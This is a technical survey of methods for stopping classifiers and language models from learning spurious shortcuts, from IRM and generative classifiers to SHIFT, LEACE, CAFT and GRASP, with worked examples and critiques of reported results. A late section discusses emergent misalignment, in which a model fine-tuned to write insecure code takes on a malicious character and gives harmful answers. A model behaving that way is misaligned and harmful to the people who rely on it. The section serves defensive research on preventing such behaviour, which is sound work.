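A developer may have data from several hospitals without knowing which cues differ between them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. It learns a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a classifier $w$ on top of it, and requires $w$ to be the best classifier in each domain separately:

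$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_d R_d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_d(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } d,$$

where $R_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$. Solving this exactly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty. It multiplies the network's output by a number fixed at 1 and penalises the gradient of each domain's loss with respect to that number. If the gradient is zero everywhere, no domain would gain from a slightly larger or smaller multiplier.

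Coloured digits show how invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to work. Suppose colour matches the label in 80% of images in one domain and 90% in another, while shape matches it in 75% of both. The best weight for a cue that is right with probability $p$ is its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. For colour this is 1.39 in one domain and 2.20 in the other, so no single weight is best in both. For shape it is 1.10 in both. IRM should therefore keep shape and reject colour, although colour is the better predictor in each domain.

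This can fail even with two spurious cues. Suppose each cue equals the label (+1 or −1) times a strength, plus independent noise of variance 1. The strengths are 2 and 1 in one hospital, and 1 and 2 in the other. Neither cue is stable across the hospitals, but their sum averages 3 times the label, with a noise variance of 2, in both. IRM's criterion therefore does not rule out the sum, and if both cues reverse at a third hospital, a classifier that relies on it will be wrong nearly every time. Each extra domain rules out only one more direction in the space of cue combinations, so ruling out all combinations of $k$ such cues takes at least $k+1$ domains, and real scans may contain dozens of these cues.

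IRM's penalty also has little effect on a network that has memorised its training data. Such a network classifies every training example correctly with very high confidence, so its loss is almost zero in every domain and the gradient is near zero whichever features it uses. IRM could penalise the intended rule when a disease is more common in one domain than another. If 40% of the scans at one hospital show pneumonia and 2% at the other, the same faint opacity should lead to different probabilities at the two hospitals, so the best classifier differs between them even if it uses only the opacity.

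Methods of this kind have also shown little advantage in fair comparisons. On the DomainBed benchmark, well-tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM) did about as well as the specialized methods. A developer with data from several domains should therefore start with well-tuned ERM, hold out one domain at a time for testing, and adopt a specialized method only if it does better on most of the held-out domains.

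### No extra labels: generative classifiers

Some recent methods require no information about the shortcut. One is the generative classifier, which learns the probability of the input given each label, $p(x \mid y)$, and chooses the class

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\; p(x \mid y)\, p(y).$$

An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a cue separates the classes, such as the water behind a bird. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it has to learn about the bird too.

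In their paper on generative classifiers, Li and colleagues classify images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They add noise to the test image, have the model predict that noise once for each class, and pick the class with the smallest error. For text, they put a class token at the start of the sequence and pick the class that makes the text most probable.

They compared this approach with ordinary training on five benchmarks, training every model from scratch and using no group labels to choose the settings. The table shows in-distribution accuracy and then accuracy under the shift, which is worst-group accuracy except on Camelyon17.

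| Dataset | ERM | Best rival under the shift | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy under all five shifts. Its gains were large on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, but on CelebA it beat a network trained on equal numbers of examples from each class by only 0.5 points, which is too little to rely on with such a small test group. On CivilComments, its average accuracy was much lower.

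The comparison tested the other methods under difficult conditions. JTT scored 32.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% in its own paper, where the network started from pretrained weights and the developers had group labels for choosing the settings. A version of last-layer retraining scored 31.6% on Waterbirds, but it balanced only the classes, so this result is not evidence against retraining with group labels. The fairest conclusion is that generative classifiers did best when nobody knew the shortcut and there were no pretrained weights. A developer who knows the shortcut or has pretrained weights may do better with an older method.

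Li and colleagues tested several explanations for the generative classifier's advantage. On CivilComments, they trained the same architecture to predict both the text and the label, with the class token at the end. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as when it predicted the label alone (35.7%), while the generative classifier reached 61.4%. Learning to model text was therefore not enough by itself. On Waterbirds, larger ordinary image networks did no better. During ordinary training, the gradient from the majority examples soon vanished, as gradient starvation predicts, but with the generative classifier it did not.

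A linear version shows that the method assumes the core feature is not too noisy. In this version, the core input equals the label plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and a shortcut input equals $B$ times the label in 90% of examples and $-B$ times the label in the rest. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative method, weights each independent input by its average divided by its variance. The shortcut's average is $0.8B$ and its variance is $0.36B^2$, so it adds $0.8/0.36 = 2.2$ to the score for the class it indicates, whatever the size of $B$. If $\sigma = 0.15$, a typical core input adds $1/0.0225 = 44$, so the core feature far outweighs the shortcut when the two disagree. If $\sigma = 0.6$, it adds only 2.8, and the classifier gets only about 63% of the exceptions right.

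Generative classifiers rely more on features that vary little within a class, so they are a poor choice if the core feature is noisy and the shortcut is consistent. For example, a hospital's metal token may vary much less than the appearance of pneumonia. This fits Li and colleagues' simulations, in which the generative method did better than logistic regression at $\sigma = 0.15$ and worse at $\sigma = 0.6$.

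Diffusion classifiers are also slow to run. With two classes and 100 noise samples, a diffusion classifier runs its network 200 times per image, while an ordinary classifier runs once. Li and colleagues describe the amount of computation currently required as impractically high.

### No extra labels: making the classifier less sensitive to the shortcut

Pal and colleagues assume instead that the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label than any single part of the core feature is. Their method, SITAR, first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from that list. An extra penalty encourages disentanglement, where each number describes a separate property, such as colour or the slant of a digit.

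For each number $z_j$, SITAR computes the size of its correlation with the label, $v_j$. It then trains the classifier on noisy codes

$$\bar{z}_j = z_j + \alpha\, v_j\, e_j,$$

where $e_j$ is random noise with variance 1 and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The classifier has to predict the right label from the noisy code and also give nearly the same output $f$ for the noisy and clean codes. For small noise, the second requirement amounts to a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of the classifier's sensitivities to each number:

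$$\alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2 \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} \right\|^2 .$$

A number with a correlation of 0.7 thus gets 49 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.1. On the coloured digits, the most correlated number had a correlation of about 0.72, and changing it changed the digit's colour but left its shape mostly the same.

SITAR can work even when no training examples contradict the shortcut, whereas reweighting and JTT need such examples. When colour always matched the label in training, SITAR scored 70.3% after the colours were reversed, and ERM scored 0%. The benefit disappeared when the code was poorly disentangled or when every number in it got equal noise. When colour was uninformative, so that there was no shortcut to remove, SITAR had lower in-distribution accuracy than ERM (68.8% compared with 74.4%).

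On photographs without exceptions, SITAR raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% on CelebA, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% on Waterbirds. Pal and colleagues say the Waterbirds result was weak because the backgrounds are complex and spread across the image, which makes them hard to isolate in one number. On Camelyon17, SITAR's accuracy at new hospitals was 83.3%, compared with 81.6% for ERM. This is not a clear improvement, because the standard deviation of SITAR's score was 2.1 points.

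With a pretrained encoder and the usual training data, SITAR scored 87.3% on the worst Waterbirds group. Pal and colleagues compare this with 79.4% for a generative classifier, but that figure matches the score of Li and colleagues' model trained from scratch. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the method and pretraining. JTT scored 86.7%, and SITAR's lead over it is well within the margin of error for a group of 642 test images.

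The correlation assumption is also risky. If a single number captures the core feature and predicts the label better than the shortcut does, SITAR will penalise the core feature most. A developer can check for this by varying the number most correlated with the label and seeing what changes in the decoded picture.

### No extra labels: hiding the evidence the network relies on

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, try to make a network use more of the evidence in each image. Their method searches for the regions whose removal most shifts the network's answer from the right class to a similar one, for example from "goose" to "coot". It replaces those regions with blurred or averaged content and trains the network to still give the original label. A network that had recognised the goose only by its head would then have to learn other parts too.

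Chen and colleagues report that this raised the accuracy of a CLIP vision transformer by 5.70% on ordinary ImageNet and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects. Since accuracy rose on both, some of the gain on ImageNet-R may come from a general improvement in the network.

The method depends on enough valid evidence remaining after masking. If it hides a whole waterbird and keeps the label, the network can only learn to predict "waterbird" from the lake, which strengthens the shortcut. Chen and colleagues filter the masks to preserve the meaning of the image, but a developer should still inspect a sample of the masked images before training.

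### Language models after pretraining

Developers usually adapt a pretrained language model with further training on examples of good answers, and this data can contain shortcuts of its own. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three common training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and minimises

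$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the trained and the original model give to the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is a related method that can learn from separate good and bad answers without pairing them.

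A model trained with this formula could learn a shortcut. If every chosen answer contains a date and no rejected answer does, the model can lower the loss just by making dates more likely. SFT doesn't use the rejected answers, but a model trained with it may still learn to imitate the dates.

Shuieh and colleagues put a spurious pattern into either 10% or 90% of the training data and trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They then tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models, first for 10% spurious data and then for 90%.

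| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, right answers contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths, right answers are all from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text, right answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a text, chosen answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

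No method was best overall. DPO and KTO were better at maths, and SFT was usually better at questions about a text. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on the task and the type of spurious pattern.

The accuracy levels reveal less about robustness than they seem to. SFT was already more than 20 points behind in maths with 10% spurious data, so the shortcut can't explain most of that gap. The change in accuracy between 10% and 90% spurious data is a better measure, and it was small for most combinations. The exception was the training data in which the chosen answer was always "no answer", where SFT lost 35.7 points, KTO 10.7 and DPO 2.5.

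Differences in training could explain this ranking. SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO and KTO each made one. SFT's learning rate was also about seven times DPO's and four times KTO's. DPO's accuracy on questions about a text was between 30% and 32% for every pattern at the 10% level, which suggests that training had changed the model very little. If so, it would also have learned little of the shortcuts in the data. A fairer test would match how far each method moves the model from its starting point, and include a version trained on clean data.

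A developer adapting a language model can apply the idea behind reweighting to the preference data before choosing an adaptation method. If 90% of chosen answers but few rejected ones contain a date, the developer can add chosen answers without dates and rejected answers with dates until the presence of a date no longer predicts which answer was chosen.

### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

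Most of these methods target one shortcut, but a dataset can have several. Suppose Waterbirds images also carried a photographer's mark that matched the label 90% of the time, independently of the background within each class. A model that used only these two cues, each weighted by its log-odds, would predict from the background (2.94) rather than the mark (2.20) whenever the two disagreed. It would be 95% accurate on data like the training set and 0% accurate on the worst group.

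The developer now reweights the four groups so that the background no longer predicts the label. The best rule that ignores the bird now follows the mark instead of the background. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on images where the background matches the label and the mark doesn't. But worst-group accuracy, the usual measure, rises from 0% to 90% because the mark is equally reliable in all four groups. The repair therefore looks successful, although the model still ignores the bird.

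When a developer removes the dominant shortcut, gradient starvation makes the network likely to learn the easiest remaining feature next, which may be another shortcut.

Reweighting can accidentally create a shortcut. If half of the 56 images of waterbirds on land had a mark that appeared in no other image, the mark would be in 2.5% of the waterbird images in the original data. After reweighting, those images would account for 25% of the waterbirds' weight, so learning the mark would lower the training loss much more.

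Defining groups by both cues would solve the problem in principle, but it would double the number of groups. In the example with the photographer's mark, only about 6 of the 56 waterbirds on land would have a misleading mark. Each would need a weight of about 100, and the network could memorise these few images even more easily. Collecting new images of these rare combinations would be more reliable than increasing their weight.

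The developer should therefore measure reliance on every suspected cue before and after the repair, including cues that initially had no effect. If reliance on the mark rises after the network stops using the background, the repair has replaced one shortcut with another.

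## Removing a shortcut from a trained network's representations

A developer who has found the internal feature that carries a cue can delete that feature from the trained network or stop later training from building on it. Either method can work even when no training example contradicts the cue, a situation in which most retraining methods would fail. But the developer has to pick the right feature and remove enough of it.

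### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on biographies labelled with profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

SHIFT has five steps.

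1. Train the biased classifier. Marks and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the activations of a language model, once for Pythia-70M and once for Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google.
2. Find the circuit. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split the model's activations into features, and the method keeps those that most affect the classifier's loss.
3. Judge the features. For each one, a person looks at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, then decides whether it is relevant to the profession.
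4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, using the altered activations.

Testing every feature in step 2 by switching it off would take too long, so the method estimates the effect from gradients. If a feature has activation $a$ and the loss is $m$, setting the feature to zero changes the loss by about

$$-a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

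Removing a feature with activation 2 and gradient −0.3 would raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier seems to rely on it. Marks and colleagues improved the estimate by averaging the gradient over ten points between the real activation and zero.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit to be irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test data.

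| Method | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT before retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT after retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
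| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The original Pythia classifier was 61.9% accurate, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Together, these figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses and about 24% of the time on female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, these two accuracies were about 95% and 91%.

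Retraining on biased data did not bring the bias back, presumably because little information about gender remained in the activations. For Gemma, only three features of the original circuit were left, so the retrained classifier must have relied mostly on information about professions that the first classifier had barely used.

The concept bottleneck, which classifies biographies by how closely their activations match a list of named concepts, also did well on Gemma. Removing neurons instead of SAE features worked badly, even when Marks and colleagues chose the neurons using balanced labels. The neurons most responsible for the gender bias also helped recognise the profession.

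Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even when the person using it doesn't know the unintended cue in advance. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because they chose the dataset for its gender cue and judged the features themselves. Telling professors from nurses is also an easy task. In a harder test, people who knew only the intended rule would judge the features.

### The spurious-correlation-removal score

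Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, turned SHIFT into an automatic score. The test trains a biased classifier, sets the few SAE features most associated with the cue to zero, and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. For example, if the ablation raises accuracy from 0.62 to 0.85 and the oracle reaches 0.93, the score is $0.23/0.31 = 0.74$, which means the ablation closed about three quarters of the gap to the oracle.

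A high score is possible even if some groups don't benefit. An accuracy of 85% could mean 98% on the two groups that match the bias and 72% on the other two. The test also picks features using labels for the cue, so a high score doesn't show that a person would have picked the right ones. And the score is for a small classifier attached to a language model, so the text that the model writes could still depend on the cue.

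The score is also unreliable for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. When the test removed 500 features, the average score was 0.351, and two SAEs' scores would have had to differ by 0.086 for a single run of each to rank them with 95% confidence. At that setting, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, better SAEs tended to score lower when the test removed many features. Chanin advises against using the score to evaluate SAEs.

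These faults don't undermine the SHIFT results, which are direct measurements of accuracy. A developer repairing one classifier doesn't need the score and can instead report worst-group accuracy before and after the repair.

### LEACE

SAE features need a person to interpret them. A developer who already has labels for the cue can instead use linear concept erasure, which changes the activations so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the cue from them. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for doing this with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

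Let $x$ be an activation vector, $\mu$ the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which examines what such methods leave behind, writes LEACE as

$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(x - \mu).$$

Read from right to left, the formula rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, takes their component in the direction where the two groups' averages differ ($P$), undoes the scaling, and subtracts the result. For a concept with two values, such as the gender labels in the biographies, this removes at most one direction. Once fitted on labelled examples, the formula can be applied to new inputs without labels.

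Afterwards both groups have the same average activation. This guarantees that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected convex loss, such as logistic loss, than one that ignores the activations. The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers, and applying a threshold to a linear score can still predict the concept better than chance. Suppose one number in the activations is always 0 for men, while for women it is 1 in three quarters of cases and −3 in the rest. Both averages are 0, but predicting "woman" whenever the number exceeds 0.5 is right 87.5% of the time if the groups are equally large.

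LEACE can also damage the core feature if the developer fits it to skewed data. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, one for profession (professor = 1, nurse = 0) and one for gender, and that 80% of professors are men and 80% of nurses are women. LEACE makes the gender number constant, but it also has to adjust the profession number because profession is correlated with gender.

| | Profession number before | Profession number after |
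|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 1 | 0.7 |
| Female professor | 1 | 1.3 |
| Male nurse | 0 | −0.3 |
| Female nurse | 0 | 0.3 |

Men and women now both average 0.5 overall, as the guarantee requires. But within each profession, women score 0.6 higher than men, so the number now contains information about gender that it didn't contain before. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts this global guarantee with a stricter condition that applies within each class.

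If gender predicts profession perfectly, as in SHIFT's training set, an eraser fitted to that data to remove gender also removes profession. A variant called SPLINCE is designed to remove the cue while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label, but it can't do both in this case. The developer should therefore fit the eraser to data in which the cue and the label are unrelated.

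### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Language models sometimes learn a shortcut during fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. The code in their training set came from prompts that asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. The model could fit the data by learning to write such code, by taking on a generally malicious character, or by doing both.

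Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) to prevent this. They find a direction $v$ of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, and remove it from the model's activations $h$ throughout fine-tuning:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Once a concept's direction is removed, training can't lower the loss by strengthening it, so it has to fit the data in other ways. Someone still has to recognise which direction represents the concept. Removing it can also harm performance if the model has a legitimate use for the concept, such as using a representation of malicious intent to recognise an exploit.

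In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems with a method called GRASP, which needs no labels for the concept and blocks only new reliance on it. GRASP applies to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small update $\Delta W$ to each of the model's weight matrices.

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, so that it learns the shortcut.
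2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest component of $\Delta W$ by singular value decomposition. This gives an input direction $v$ that the update reads from and an output direction $u$ that it writes to.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model. At every step, remove that component from the gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u^\top g\, v)\, u v^\top.$$

The new training then barely changes $u^\top W v$, the strength of the connection from $v$ to $u$, so the model keeps using the concept as it did before.

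### When the strongest component is the shortcut

GRASP relies on the strongest component of the update being the shortcut rather than the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this is true under three assumptions.

- The unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every training example, and only the size of the push varies.
- The task is complex, so its average update $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over many directions. Their number is $r_T$.
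- The link between trait and task surprises the original model, so the trait's average push $\bar{\alpha}_S$ is much larger than the task's.

If $u_S$ and $v_S$ are the trait's true directions, the directions from step 2 satisfy

$$|u^\top u_S|\,|v^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\|\mu_T\|}{\bar{\alpha}_S\sqrt{r_T}} - \text{(noise)},$$

where the noise term shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the task's push is half as strong as the trait's and spreads over 25 directions, the bound is 0.8 before noise. If the pushes are equally strong and the task has only four directions, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

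Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the theorem doesn't apply when the trait isn't spurious. But the algorithm always finds a strongest component and blocks it. On a simple task, such as telling two kinds of bird apart, that component could encode the task itself, so the developer still has to inspect what GRASP has found.

The main experiment used a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The table gives the share of answers to general questions that were misaligned, excluding incoherent answers, and the share of code completions that were insecure. Writing insecure code is the task in this experiment.

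| Method | Misaligned answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The original model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so GRASP with three passes kept about 97% of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning, and the better CAFT version kept about 88%. The difference in misalignment is less certain because the test used only 800 answers, 100 to each of eight prompts. A rate of 0.5% is about four answers, and a true rate of up to 0.4% could produce none.

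Two experiments on a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model gave mixed results. In one, the training data contained subtly bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed the style of the training data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the same direction from the activations during fine-tuning, as CAFT does, left 1.3% of answers misaligned but preserved the style better. Removing it only when the model was in use left 0.3% misaligned, but the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 questions and became much worse at the medical task.

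In the other experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same original model on financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the documents leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score for right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP limited the rise to 0.397. They report that GRASP also improved the financial content of the answers, which scored 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so its financial answers got worse even with GRASP.

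### Editing CLIP's weights

An edit can also work without any training. CLIP matches images with text, so it can classify a photograph of a bird by comparing it with descriptions of each class. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) removed background information from a CLIP vision transformer without using any images.

Gentile and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the matrix that determines what each attention head in the last four layers writes into the residual stream. This splits each head into 64 components. They described each component by a few phrases whose CLIP text representations add up to approximately the component's direction. One description included "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". A language model then picked out the components related to backgrounds, and the researchers set those components' strengths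 to zero.

| Model on Waterbirds | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random components removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads removed (TextSpan) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background components removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control makes it likely that the descriptions identified the right components. The advantage over TextSpan, an earlier method that describes and removes whole heads, is small given that the smallest test groups have 642 images. The repaired model's worst-group accuracy is also well below the 86.7% that Just Train Twice reached, although that method trained on thousands of Waterbirds images and CLIP had trained on none. A developer who also uses CLIP to recognise scenes should keep an unedited copy, because the deleted components may encode core features for that task.

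### How these repairs fail

The directions that represent the cue and the core feature may overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, removing the cue's direction leaves 80% of the core feature's signal, and if it is 0.9, removal leaves 44%. Retraining the final classifier can compensate by giving the remaining signal more weight, as long as that signal is still strong enough relative to the noise. This may be why SHIFT's accuracy on Gemma was 76.0% before retraining and 95.0% after.

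Training can also rebuild the cue from other features. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested a version of their method that used labelled answers to find the direction to block. Misaligned answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two. They attribute the rise to the model encoding the malicious character along new directions. GRASP didn't show this rise in three passes, but a developer who trains for longer should keep checking for it.

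Even without further training, part of the cue may survive because the SAE has spread it over several features. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) points out that features in most SAEs can't be negative, so "male" and "female" tend to become separate features. If a classifier adds 2 to its score for women and subtracts 2 for men, deleting only the "female" feature removes half of the difference. A general feature may also fail to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. For example, a "female" feature might miss biographies that activate a feature for one particular woman's name. Finally, an SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the part it misses may contain some of the cue.

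The person judging the features may mislabel one. If a feature is active on descriptions of caring for patients, but every example the judge sees is about a woman, the judge might call it "female" and delete some of the best evidence that someone is a nurse. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) also note in *Aligned Training* that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds often learn different features. It is safer to have two people judge the features independently, and to test each disputed feature by deleting it alone and checking the groups where cue and label disagree.

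A repair may also pass its test and fail under a different distribution shift. In SHIFT's biased training set, the professors' biographies, which are all about men, might also be longer than the nurses'. Balancing the test data by gender wouldn't reveal a classifier that had switched from gender to length, because length would still predict profession for both men and women.

### Editing or retraining

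The last row of the SHIFT table comes closest to a direct comparison. A classifier trained on balanced data, which is a form of last-layer retraining, reached 91.9% on the worst group for Pythia and 93.1% for Gemma, compared with 89.0% and 92.9% for SHIFT. Training on balanced data worked slightly better on Pythia and about equally well on Gemma, without anyone having to interpret features. The comparison doesn't show how SHIFT would do against retraining on only a few hundred balanced examples, which is the choice a developer would usually face.

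Editing has the clearest advantage when balanced examples don't exist or would be very expensive to collect, for example when every scan of a rare disease came from one hospital. It also works well for cues that nobody suspected until they saw the features, and for models that must be repaired once and then used for many tasks.

The edit saves less data than it seems to, because the developer still needs data to check that it worked. Measuring a worst-group accuracy of about 90% to within 5 points takes roughly 140 examples per group, or 560 for four groups. That is about the size of the balanced Waterbirds sample that a developer could use to retrain a final layer. A developer with that many examples can retrain the final layer on half of them and compare the result with the edited network on the other half.

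SHIFT also needs SAEs for the model, and training them takes a lot of computation. Developers can download SAEs for some open models and may be able to reuse them after modifying a model. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of two language models and found that the original SAEs still worked, though slightly less well than new ones.

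For fine-tuned language models, changing the data may be simpler than either repair. When Betley and colleagues framed the same insecure code as teaching material, the model did not become misaligned. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not compare GRASP with a rewritten dataset, so a developer who can rewrite the prompts has reason to try that first.
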